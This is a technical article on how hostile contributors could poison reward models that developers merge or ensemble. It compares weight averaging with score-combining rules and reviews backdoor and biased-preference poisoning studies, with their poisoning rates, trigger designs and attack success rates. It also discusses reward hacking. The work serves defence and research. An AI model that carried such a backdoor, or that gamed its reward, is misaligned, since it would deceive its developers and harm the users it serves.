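# Poisoning risks when reward models from untrusted contributors are merged

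## Reward models, merging and what a contributor controls

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in place of human judgment because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. People compare a sample of the answers, and the reward model learns to reproduce their comparisons. Developers then use its scores to train the assistant's language model, called the policy, so anyone who influences the reward model also indirectly influences the policy.

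Developers can download reward models, reuse other people's preference data, or combine the weights of several reward models into one merged model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Each option involves a contributor, meaning a person or organisation that supplies a reward model or the preference data for one. A hostile contributor can plant a preference that the developer didn't ask for, and merging may carry it into the policy. How much of this the developer can detect depends on what the contributor supplied and how the developer combines the contributions.

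### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced weight averaging for reward models, describe the standard recipe. The developer takes a model that already follows instructions, adds a linear layer that outputs a single number, and trains the result on a preference dataset. Each record in the dataset holds a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that a labeller preferred, and an answer y⁻ that the labeller passed over. The labeller can be a person or another language model. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of choice:

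$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here r_φ(x, y) is the score that a reward model with weights φ gives to answer y, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score, uses σ to convert the difference into the probability that a labeller would choose the preferred answer, and penalises the model more the further that probability falls below one. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, which gives a probability of 0.5. It drops to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two points.

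The loss is calculated the same way whether or not a label is honest. If the two answers in a record are swapped, the same formula pushes the weights in the opposite direction. Dishonest labels can be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement, which is common in real datasets. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between the labellers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

The loss also determines only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how an Amazon team trained a language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public preference datasets. The preferred answers in one dataset averaged −4.23, while the rejected answers in another averaged 12.08. Neither average is suspicious, because a score on its own means very little. A reviewer looking for a planted preference has to compare the scores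 of answers to the same prompt.

Developers use the reward model's score in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This often repeats for thousands of steps, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights.

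Both methods maximise the reward model's score, so they favour answers it overrates as well as answers that are good. In what is usually called reward hacking, the policy exploits loopholes in the reward model, and the score rises while the answers get worse. These loopholes can arise by accident, but a hostile contributor can also build one on purpose and rely on the developer's own optimiser to find it.

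### The merge

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can subtract one model from another. Let φ₀ be the base model and φᵢ the reward model that contributor i made from it. The contributor's task vector is the difference, τᵢ = φᵢ − φ₀: everything that fine-tuning changed. The merged reward model is the base plus a weighted sum of these changes:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\tau_i$$

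The developer chooses the merging coefficients λᵢ. If every coefficient equals 1/n, the formula gives the plain average of the n models, as in *WARM*. Unequal coefficients are also common. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a reward model with a language model for mathematics, using coefficients of 0.65 and 0.35 respectively. They kept the reward model's last layer because the mathematics model had no matching layer. Accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 68.2% to 85.2% with one of the two mathematics models they tried. Performance fell when the mathematics model's coefficient was large, and they recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

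With ten contributors and equal coefficients, each task vector enters the sum at a tenth of its size. This dilutes a poisoned contribution, but the formula doesn't limit the length of a task vector. A contributor can cancel the dilution, at least in theory, by submitting a task vector ten times the usual length. A developer who wants a limit has to impose it separately.

Merging works only if the models share a base. The subtraction already requires the same architecture, so that each number in one model has a counterpart in the other, but this is not enough. Swapping two of a neural network's internal units, along with their connections, changes its list of numbers but not what it computes, so many different arrangements are equivalent. Two networks trained from scratch will generally settle into different arrangements, and averaging them mixes units with unrelated functions. Shared pre-training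 prevents this by keeping the fine-tuned models close together. When Ramé and colleagues interpolated between two reward models that shared their pre-training, the blend's accuracy at ranking answers was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. They add that this fails for networks trained from scratch, even when those networks start from the same random numbers.

A common base helps both the developer and a malicious contributor. The developer can subtract it from every submission and examine what is left. But contributors need the base to take part, so each one knows the starting point of everyone else's model. Developers who cannot arrange a common base can keep the models separate and combine their scores in a score ensemble, which costs more to run.

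### What the contributor hands over

Contributors differ in how much they control, and so in how much they leave open to inspection.

| The contributor controls | Typical route | What the developer can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Texts only | Prompts, answers or chat logs that the developer has others label | Every text, every label, the training run and the resulting weights |
| Texts and preference labels | Annotation work, or a donated preference dataset | The same items, but with no correct answer to hold the labels against |
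| Finished weights | A reward model on a public repository | The weights, the task vector, and the scores on any input the developer tries; the training data only if the contributor publishes it |

Someone who supplies only texts controls which answers are compared, but not which one labellers prefer. If the better answer in every submitted pair also praises a certain product, the reward model will learn to score praise for that product highly, even if the labellers are honest. The developer has good remedies, since it can search the texts for such patterns and rewrite or discard them. Some newer pipelines weaken the distinction between texts and labels, because users who write messages are in effect supplying labels too. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models directly on feedback found in users' conversations, without human-annotated preference pairs, and matches or beats conventional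 reward models on standard benchmarks.

Control of the labels is harder to police. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels but cannot change the texts, a narrower power than the one in the table. They note that an attacker could do this by signing up as an annotator on a crowd-work site, getting hired through an outsourcing firm, bribing existing annotators, or infecting a user's device with software that submits false comparisons. They also point out that preferences are subjective, so a reviewer cannot tell a flipped label from an unusual opinion. The developer still controls training, so it can leave out one contributor's records, train again, and see what changes.

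The developer no longer has that option when the contributor hands over weights. The contributor may have used any texts and any labels, and may have edited the weights after training, so this level of control includes the other two. A description of the training data helps little unless the developer can repeat the training. The usual software precautions don't solve the problem either. SafeTensors is a file format designed to prevent hidden code from running when a model is loaded, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a review of security threats to generative AI, that it does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself. They also find little adoption of cryptographic signing for models, though even a valid signature would only establish who sent the file.

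### Backdoors and biased preferences

A hostile contributor may want a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a style or a topic. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) gives an exact definition for reward models. Take a prompt p with a harmless answer and a harmful one. On the plain prompt, the poisoned reward model scores the harmless answer higher, as it should. Add the trigger t to the prompt and the order reverses:

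$$r_\phi(p,\,y_{\text{harmful}}) < r_\phi(p,\,y_{\text{harmless}}), \qquad r_\phi(p+t,\,y_{\text{harmful}}) > r_\phi(p+t,\,y_{\text{harmless}})$$

The attacker in that paper is an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful, ends them with a secret word, and labels the worse answer as the better one. If the attack works, the finished assistant behaves normally for everyone except people who know the word.

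In the paper's design, the policy trains on the same prompts as the reward model, so it is exposed to the trigger during reinforcement learning and rewarded for responding to it. A contributor who supplies only weights for a merged reward model does not choose those prompts. If the trigger never appears in them, the policy gets no reward for responding to it, and the backdoor may stay in the reward model. Best-of-N lacks this protection because the reward model scores answers to live prompts, including any that contain the trigger. Controlling the training prompts is therefore a defence that a developer can keep while accepting outside weights.

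The other goal is a biased preference, which operates on ordinary inputs without a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (2023) introduces a preference for long answers. In one of its experiments, poisoning raised average answer length from 42.3 to 55.1, while the share of harmful answers stayed at about 20%. A developer who tested only for harm would have missed the change. Longer answers are fairly harmless, but Wu and colleagues describe more serious aims, such as making a competitor's product score badly or getting an assistant to withhold vaccine information when a user asks about an infectious disease.

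A biased preference shows up in everyday use, so it is easier to find by accident than a backdoor, but it is harder to prove malicious because reward models from honest contributors have biases too. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) mentions OpenAI's "goblin" episode of 2026, in which a reward signal nobody had noticed caused an odd behaviour without any attacker.

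Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, this is the share of triggered prompts on which a reward model scores the harmful answer above the harmless one, or on which a policy gives a harmful answer. A biased preference has no trigger, so the rate is something like the share of rival answers that the favoured answer outscores.

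The success rate means little without a baseline. A clean reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly gets the other 30% wrong, so a success rate of 30% would be no evidence of an attack. In the length experiment, the poisoned policy wrote longer answers than the clean one on 69% of prompts, but flipping labels at random produced longer answers on 43%, so the attack accounts for the 26-point difference.

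### How often developers combine outside contributions

Researchers commonly use preference data from outside sources. Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets for the last stage of their training and used the prompts from one of them. Lin and colleagues trained their reward model on a public preference dataset. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert parts of a reward model into one, also used a public preference dataset for training.

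Developers also use complete reward models made by others. The Amazon team took all of its learned reward in the final stage from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open model from another group, and used it to train a 106-billion-parameter policy. They ran this stage last, partly to limit how long the policy trains against a reward it can game. That precaution addresses accidental loopholes, but it would also shorten exposure to a planted one. When a developer uses a single outside model instead of merging several, there is no honest majority to dilute a bad contribution.

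Large developers merge reward models, but the documented case is internal. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, among the rewards for Gemma 3, and mentions no outside contributors. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its post-training as similar to Gemma 3's but does not mention reward-model averaging.

Published examples of merging with a stranger's reward model are much rarer. The clearest is from NC Research. According to its *Model Card for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B*, NC Research trained an intermediate reward model and merged it with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which another developer had published. The accompanying paper, *OffsetBias* (2024), adds that most of the intermediate model's 80,000 training records came from data that FsfairX's author had released. NC Research could therefore inspect some of the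 data behind the outside weights, which is more than the lowest row of the table guarantees. The model card reports scores for quality and for known biases such as length, but no backdoor test.

*DogeRM* merged mathematics models downloaded from public repositories into a reward model, so its contributors included people who had never built a reward model. In one experiment, the reward model also came from outside the team. This was research, and the team ran no reinforcement learning with the merged models.

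Pipelines that gather preferences from many independent parties remain mostly proposals. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) proposed one, and *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) still argued for the idea in November 2026. People are considering merged reward models with several untrusted contributors, but very few cases are publicly documented. Private cases may well exist, since companies do not publish everything they do.

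### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to poison one of several scalar reward models, merge them, and train a policy on the result. Existing papers cover parts of this process. *UMM-RM* merges and then trains a policy, but includes no attacker. The poisoning papers on backdoors and answer length include an attacker and train a policy, but use only one reward model. *BadJudge*, which studies language models that act as judges, includes an attacker and a merge.

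Assessing the risk means reasoning from these pieces and from two neighbouring fields: the merging of poisoned classifiers and language models, and federated learning, in which many participants repeatedly send updates to a shared model. Findings from both apply imperfectly to reward models. A backdoor in a classifier counts as defeated once it is too weak to change the chosen category, but a reward model has no such threshold. If a merge shrinks a planted bonus to a fifth of a point, the bonus can still decide between two nearly tied answers in best-of-N, and reinforcement learning can exploit it at every step. In federated learning, a participant gets many chances to intervene and the developer gets many chances to notice, whereas a reward model is usually submitted only once.

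*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* also provides some direct evidence that reinforcement learning on clean data can amplify a backdoor that rarely appears beforehand. Researchers planted a behaviour in two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, during fine-tuning, then began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint where the behaviour appeared at most 0.2% of the time. The backdoor was in the policy, not a reward model, so the result does not settle what a merged reward model would pass on. However, it does make a near-zero attack success rate, measured before the policy trains, a weak reason to approve a merge.

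## Averaging weights or combining scores

A developer with several reward models can average their weights into one merged model, or run them all as a score ensemble and combine the scores they give each answer. The two designs often behave almost identically on ordinary inputs, but they differ in what a hostile contributor can do, because only the ensemble produces a separate score from each contributor's model.

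### How WARM builds one model from several

Ramé and colleagues start from a single language model trained to summarise Reddit posts, and give every reward model the same initial last layer. They fine-tune several copies on one preference dataset, varying the order of the records, the learning rate and the dropout probability (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random). Some runs start from slightly earlier checkpoints of the same base. They then take the plain average of the resulting weights.

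The copies have to differ, since averaging identical models achieves nothing, but they also have to stay close enough for the average to work. The name for this closeness is linear mode connectivity. Two reward models φ₁ and φ₂ have it if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

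where Acc is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer at least as high as the rejected one. The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two accuracies, as described earlier. The blends that Ramé and colleagues tested did better than this minimum, though by less than one percentage point.

*ACLArena* (2026), which merges language models trained as agents, relies on the same property. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging without such structure often makes the models interfere destructively. But the property only concerns accuracy on a test set, so a poisoned reward model that ranks ordinary pairs well can satisfy it. A successful merge is therefore no evidence that the contributions were clean.

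For the main experiment, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries unlike those in the training data. They averaged the weights of the best six and used the resulting model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. After 3,500 steps, this policy's summaries won 79.4% of comparisons against those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. A large language model judged the comparisons using the same method that had labelled the training preferences, so the figure measures how well the policy satisfied that labeller, and people might have judged differently. Averaging all ten models delayed reward hacking but did not raise peak performance, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

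### What averaging keeps and what it weakens

If the task vectors are short, averaging the models' weights gives nearly the same score as averaging their scores, because a small change in a model's weights changes its score roughly in proportion. *Merge and Guide* (2025) found that merging two value models, which score partial answers to steer a language model as it writes, gave almost the same results as combining their predictions. The approximation gets worse as task vectors get longer, and each contributor chooses the length of its own task vector.

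Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging has a further advantage when labels are noisy. They analyse a simplified network with two layers, in which the first layer either extracts a given feature of the input or doesn't, and the second layer uses whatever the first extracted. Let pⱼ be the probability that a training run learns feature j, and let sⱼ(x) be the evidence that the feature provides about input x. As the number of runs grows, the two designs approach

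$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x) \approx \sum_j p_j\, s_j(x), \qquad r_{\text{merged}}(x) \approx \sum_j p_j^{2}\, s_j(x)$$

The square appears because averaging dilutes the feature once in each layer, and the two dilutions multiply. A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength in both designs. One that a fifth of the runs learn keeps 20% of its strength in the ensemble and 4% in the merge. Under similar assumptions, a network with L layers would scale a feature by pⱼ to the power L, so deeper networks would weaken rare features more.

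To test the idea, they swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a merge of two reward models with an ensemble of the same two. The merge reproduced fewer of the swapped labels, so it had memorised less of the noise. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training records, but more accurate on summaries from new sources. That gain was small, since all the accuracies in the main plot for new summaries lie between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

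This test used random label noise within one team's dataset, not a coordinated attack. Randomly swapped labels have no pattern, so a model can only fit them by memorising individual records, and each run memorises different ones. An attacker who always favours the same product or opinion creates a pattern that a model can learn as easily as any honest preference. If those labels are in data that every run uses, pⱼ is close to one and averaging removes almost nothing. If they are in only one contributor's data, the theory predicts that averaging removes more of their effect, but Ramé and colleagues only suggest merging models from different groups of labellers as a future extension.

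The formula also assumes that each run learns a feature at the same strength. In the two-layer network, a feature that one of five models holds at normal strength keeps 1/25 of that strength after the merge. A malicious contributor can cancel this dilution too, by making the feature five times as strong in each layer. Real networks are more complicated, but attacks built to survive merging exploit this ability to choose a feature's strength.

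### A benign case of one model's influence

*DogeRM*, which merged mathematics models into a reward model, gives some evidence of how much can pass from one contributor into a merge, although it did not involve an attack. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues merged the original reward model, a mathematics model and a programming model with coefficients of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The merged model kept the full 17-point gain in mathematics reported earlier, when the same mathematics model had a coefficient of 0.35 and no programming model was included. The programming model may have helped a little, since merging it alone raised the mathematics score by 3.6 points.

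Each of five equal contributors would have a coefficient of 0.2. At that weight, knowledge found mainly in one model still changed the merged reward model's judgement across a whole subject. This is a reason not to assume that averaging removes whatever only one contributor brings. It does not refute the theory of Ramé and colleagues, because mathematical skill builds on features that the other models partly share, and a planted preference may not build on such features.

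The change would also have been hard to notice for a developer who tested only ordinary chat and safety. When Lin and colleagues merged the same mathematics model alone, at 0.35, accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.1% on ordinary chat and from 44.6% to 43.8% on safety.

Some parts of a merged model may not be averaged. Lin and colleagues averaged the entries for words and word fragments that were in both models' vocabularies, but copied the others unchanged from whichever model had them. The 1/n dilution does not apply to copied parts like these or to the reward model's last layer, so a developer should record which contributor supplied each one.

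### Rules for combining scores

A score ensemble sends every answer to all n reward models and applies a rule to the n scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules, which they call mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

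The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts the variance of the models' scores, multiplied by a number α that the developer chooses, so an answer gets a lower score when the models disagree about it.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule from one expression, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over the possible scores and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. In between, the first two terms of the expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. The choice of rule therefore determines how pessimistic to be about genuine uncertainty, but none of the three is designed for a member whose scores have been deliberately corrupted.

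Coste and colleagues say that taking the mean score does not protect against a single bad member. If one model overrates an answer, the policy can still exploit that error, even when the others score the answer correctly. Taking the minimum score protects against overrating, provided at least one model scores the answer accurately.

Averaging the scores of more reward models reduces their independent errors, but not a bias that all the models share or one that a fixed proportion of contributors plants. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of n models grows, a policy trained on its mean score approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the models are independent draws from one distribution. But if one contributor in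 five adds a one-point bonus to a favoured kind of answer, the mean keeps a 0.2-point bonus however many contributors there are.

A policy can greatly amplify a bonus as small as 0.2. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β), up to a constant, where β is now the penalty's strength. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by e², or about 7.4. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that reinforcement learning fell well short of this optimum in their two tasks, while best-of-N came close.

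The drawback of an ensemble is the compute it needs, because each answer requires one forward pass per model. Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two models in reinforcement learning for this reason. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, in which one shared network processes the answer, several small last layers score it, and the developer takes the minimum score. That design suits a single team better than a group of strangers, since every last layer depends on the same shared network.

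### What the comparisons found

Researchers have compared these methods several times, always with unpoisoned models. Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as ground truth. With 25% of the labels wrong, best-of-N selection eventually began to choose worse answers when it used the mean score, but kept improving when it used the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted rule. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which reduced performance.

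Later results are less favourable to the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found only small differences between rules, with the mean usually best or close to it and the minimum worse overall. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on RewardBench with five reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. A single model scored 82.9%, the mean 84.8%, the uncertainty-weighted rule 84.0% and the minimum 82.4%. The minimum used five times as much compute as the single model and was slightly less accurate.

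Methods that are more accurate on a fixed benchmark may not be better at resisting a policy that searches for errors, so their ranking can change once a policy is trained. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained policies with WARM and with all three ensemble rules, then had GPT-4 compare each one with a policy trained by their own method. Their method won least often against the minimum on helpfulness and general instructions, against WARM on harmlessness, and against the uncertainty-weighted rule on summarisation. The comparison is indirect because WARM and the ensemble rules were not tested against each other, but none of them did best on all four tests.

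The choice of ensemble members seems to matter more than the rule for combining them. Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then built reward models on them. In best-of-N summarisation, summaries chosen by the mean score of five reward models with different pre-training won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy. The win rate was 87.3% for five models that shared their pre-training and 85.3% for the average single model. Only a score ensemble can combine models with different pre-training.

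Disagreement among an ensemble's members also appears to be a poor warning sign of trouble. In tests by Sun and colleagues, members disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on unfamiliar material, including legal questions and Japanese text. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Gleave and Irving that disagreement within an ensemble is only weakly related to error, which they attributed partly to the members sharing a base model. Disagreement may be better at revealing a preference planted by one contributor, since the other members don't share it, but these experiments did not test that.

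### Scores without a common zero or scale

Before combining scores, a developer has to make them comparable. The training loss fixes only the differences between scores, so each model can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum meaningless, because the lowest score may come from whichever model has the lowest constant. The mean avoids this problem because each model's constant shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. To make the minimum usable, they add a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A developer who receives finished weights can instead subtract each model's average score over the candidate answers.

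The scale of the scores is a bigger security problem. If a contributor multiplies every score by ten, the model ranks all answers as before, so its accuracy on RewardBench stays the same, but it has ten times as much influence on the mean. A large scale doesn't prove bad intent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that preference labels record which answer won but not by how much, so even a model that fits them perfectly can be far from the true size of a preference. Averaging the weights has the same problem, because an enlarged last layer is included in the average.

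The usual solution is to normalise each model's scores before combining them. For reward models that score several answers to one prompt, *DARC* (2026) subtracts the model's mean score for that prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of its scores for that prompt. Developers of image generators have the same problem even with honest rewards. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that the reward with the highest variance dominates a plain weighted sum, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also normalises each reward separately before combining them.

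*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) describes a weakness in each kind of normalisation. Replacing scores with ranks discards the strength of each preference. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 is sensitive to outliers. Dividing by a standard deviation measured beforehand can fail when the inputs change, and a backdoor changes a model's behaviour on inputs the developer is unlikely to have measured.

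Normalising within each prompt avoids that last weakness and stops a contributor from gaining influence by inflating every score, but the contributor can still concentrate its influence on one answer. Suppose its model gives one of 16 answers a high score and the rest the same low score. After normalisation, the favoured answer is √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the contributor can roughly double its influence on that answer.

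### Five models and one inflated score

A small example shows what is at stake. Four honest reward models compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and prefer A by 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.6 points. A fifth prefers B by 10. The mean margin in favour of A is

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 - 10}{5} = -1.28$$

so B wins, although four of the five models prefer A. Now suppose that the developer clips the margins, treating any margin above 1.5 as 1.5 and any below −1.5 as −1.5. The honest margins don't change, but the fifth becomes −1.5:

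$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 - 1.5}{5} = +0.42$$

A wins, and would still win if the fifth model preferred B by a thousand points. (The median of the five margins, 0.8, also favours A.)

Clipping limits a contributor's influence without removing it. If the four honest models had each preferred A by only 0.3, their total of 1.2 would be less than the fifth model's 1.5, and B would win. A tighter limit would let A win here, but it would also bring the rule closer to a simple vote, which ignores how strongly each model prefers an answer. The honest models' usual margins are a sensible guide for setting the limit, as long as the developer measures them on models it trusts.

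The cautious rules can fail on the same example. Suppose the honest models all score B at 0. If the fifth model scores A at 5 and B at 15, the minimum is 0.6 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. If it scores A at −10 and B at 0, it still favors B by 10 points, but the minimum for A falls to −10 and B wins. The uncertainty-weighted rule with α at 0.5 gives the same two winners.

Both rules ignore or penalise a lone model that praises a bad answer, but a lone model can still make a good answer lose. Subtracting each model's average doesn't fix the minimum here, because A's lowest score is then −5 and B's is −0.6. Even after clipping the fifth model's margin to 1.5, B wins with a lowest score of −0.6 against A's −0.75. This weakness is serious because some attackers only want to suppress answers, as in the earlier example of an assistant that withholds vaccine information.

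When contributors are untrusted, averaging the clipped margins from a score ensemble is a safer starting point than a plain weight average or the ensemble's minimum score. The extra compute may be tolerable, since the Amazon team's reward model was less than a tenth the size of its policy, and five such models would together have had fewer than half as many parameters as the policy. Weight averaging is more attractive when the reward models are large or the contributors are known, and its resistance to random label noise helps in either case.

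| | Weight averaging | Score ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of scoring one answer | One forward pass, however many contributors there are | One forward pass per contributor, and memory for every model |
| What a single contributor can change | Any part of the merged model's behaviour, with no fixed limit unless the developer restricts the length of task vectors; any copied part enters at full strength | Only its own score. Under a plain mean, that score can outweigh all the others; under the minimum, it can sink any answer; with margins clipped at c, it can move the mean margin by at most 2c/n |
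| What stays inspectable after combination | One score per answer. To see a contributor's effect, the developer must keep the original models and merge again without it | Every contributor's score for every answer. The developer can see who disagreed and recalculate the result without any one of them |

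## What poisoned preferences do to one reward model and the model it trains

A developer who combines reward models hopes the clean ones will offset a poisoned one. How much they must offset depends on what a poisoned reward model can do alone and how much of its effect reaches the policy. Researchers have mostly studied this by training a single reward model on tampered preference data. A contributor who supplies finished weights can do the same tampering in private, with any share of bad records, so the poisoning rates below limit only annotators and data donors.

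### A backdoor from 212 examples

The reference point for backdoors is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr measured the effects on both the reward model and the policy. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the harmlessness part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They poisoned between 212 and 4,253 records, or 0.5% to 10% of the data, by adding a secret word to the prompt and swapping the two answers' labels. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs, once as written and once with the secret word added to every prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in which the harmless answer scored higher.

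| Records poisoned | 7B, ordinary pairs | 7B, triggered pairs | 13B, ordinary pairs | 13B, triggered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

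With 212 poisoned examples, the 7B model ranked the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, compared with 26.7% with no poison. Reversing all of the clean 7B model's rankings would give an accuracy of 26.7%, so the 27.2% in the last row is close to complete reversal. The pairs that a model had ranked most confidently also tended to become its most confident mistakes. In an ensemble that takes a plain mean of the scores, errors that large could outweigh the scores of several clean models.

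None of this shows up on ordinary pairs, where accuracy never changed by more than 1.6 points. Poisoned data can also improve a model's test results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on data designed both to raise a benchmark score and to plant a backdoor. Scores rose in all 30 configurations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. They did not test reward models, but the result is a reason not to trust a contribution just because it does well on a leaderboard.

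### Why the policy needed ten times as much

Rando and Tramèr then trained 7B and 13B policies by reinforcement learning against poisoned 7B reward models. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the secret word. The researchers removed the word from the prompts before a clean reward model scored the answers, so that only the answers could affect the score. The backdoor appeared in both policies when 5% of the records were poisoned, ten times the smallest share that had broken the reward model, and was stronger at 10%. On prompts without the word, the policies stayed as harmless as before.

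The reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs doesn't explain why 5% worked and 4% did not, because it was similar at both doses (28.2% and 30.4%). The dose also determined how often the policy saw the trigger, because the policy trained on the same prompts as the reward model. At 5%, one prompt in twenty contained the secret word and gave the policy a chance to earn reward for a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest that extra poison helps the attack by making the reward model more confident and by giving the policy more practice.

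Results from two variations fit that account. When reinforcement learning included a second pass over the data, a 3% poisoning rate was enough to implant a backdoor, although it was weaker than at 5%. A 3% rate was also enough when every poisoned record concerned the same harmful topic, but that backdoor worked much less well on other topics.

The 5% threshold is therefore a poor guide to what is safe in a merged reward model. In this experiment, the strength of the backdoor and the number of triggered prompts rose together, but a supplier of weights controls only the backdoor's strength. A weaker backdoor might be enough if the developer's prompts often contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr did not vary the two factors separately, so their results don't show how much weaker it could be.

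Reinforcement learning also extended the backdoor to prompts and topics that were not in the poisoned data. Policies trained only to imitate the preferred answers in that data did not give harmful answers to these when the trigger was present. The extra training stage did, however, make the backdoor harder to plant.

### Backdoors that respond to unseen triggers

A secret word has drawbacks for an attacker, because ordinary users never type it and a developer who discovers it can filter it out. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, planted a backdoor that instead responds to angry phrasing in requests that already have violent intent. They measured only the policy, and most of their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

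With 1% of the data poisoned, a Llama-3.1-8B policy gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests containing angry phrases that were not in its training data. With 10% poisoned, it did so for 85.6%. When the same model was poisoned with a fixed rare word instead, it gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 51.2% of these requests, so the new method's rates were 24 and 34 points higher. The two attacks produced almost identical rates of harmful answers on normal inputs, about 24% and 28%, so a developer could not have used those inputs to tell which backdoor was present.

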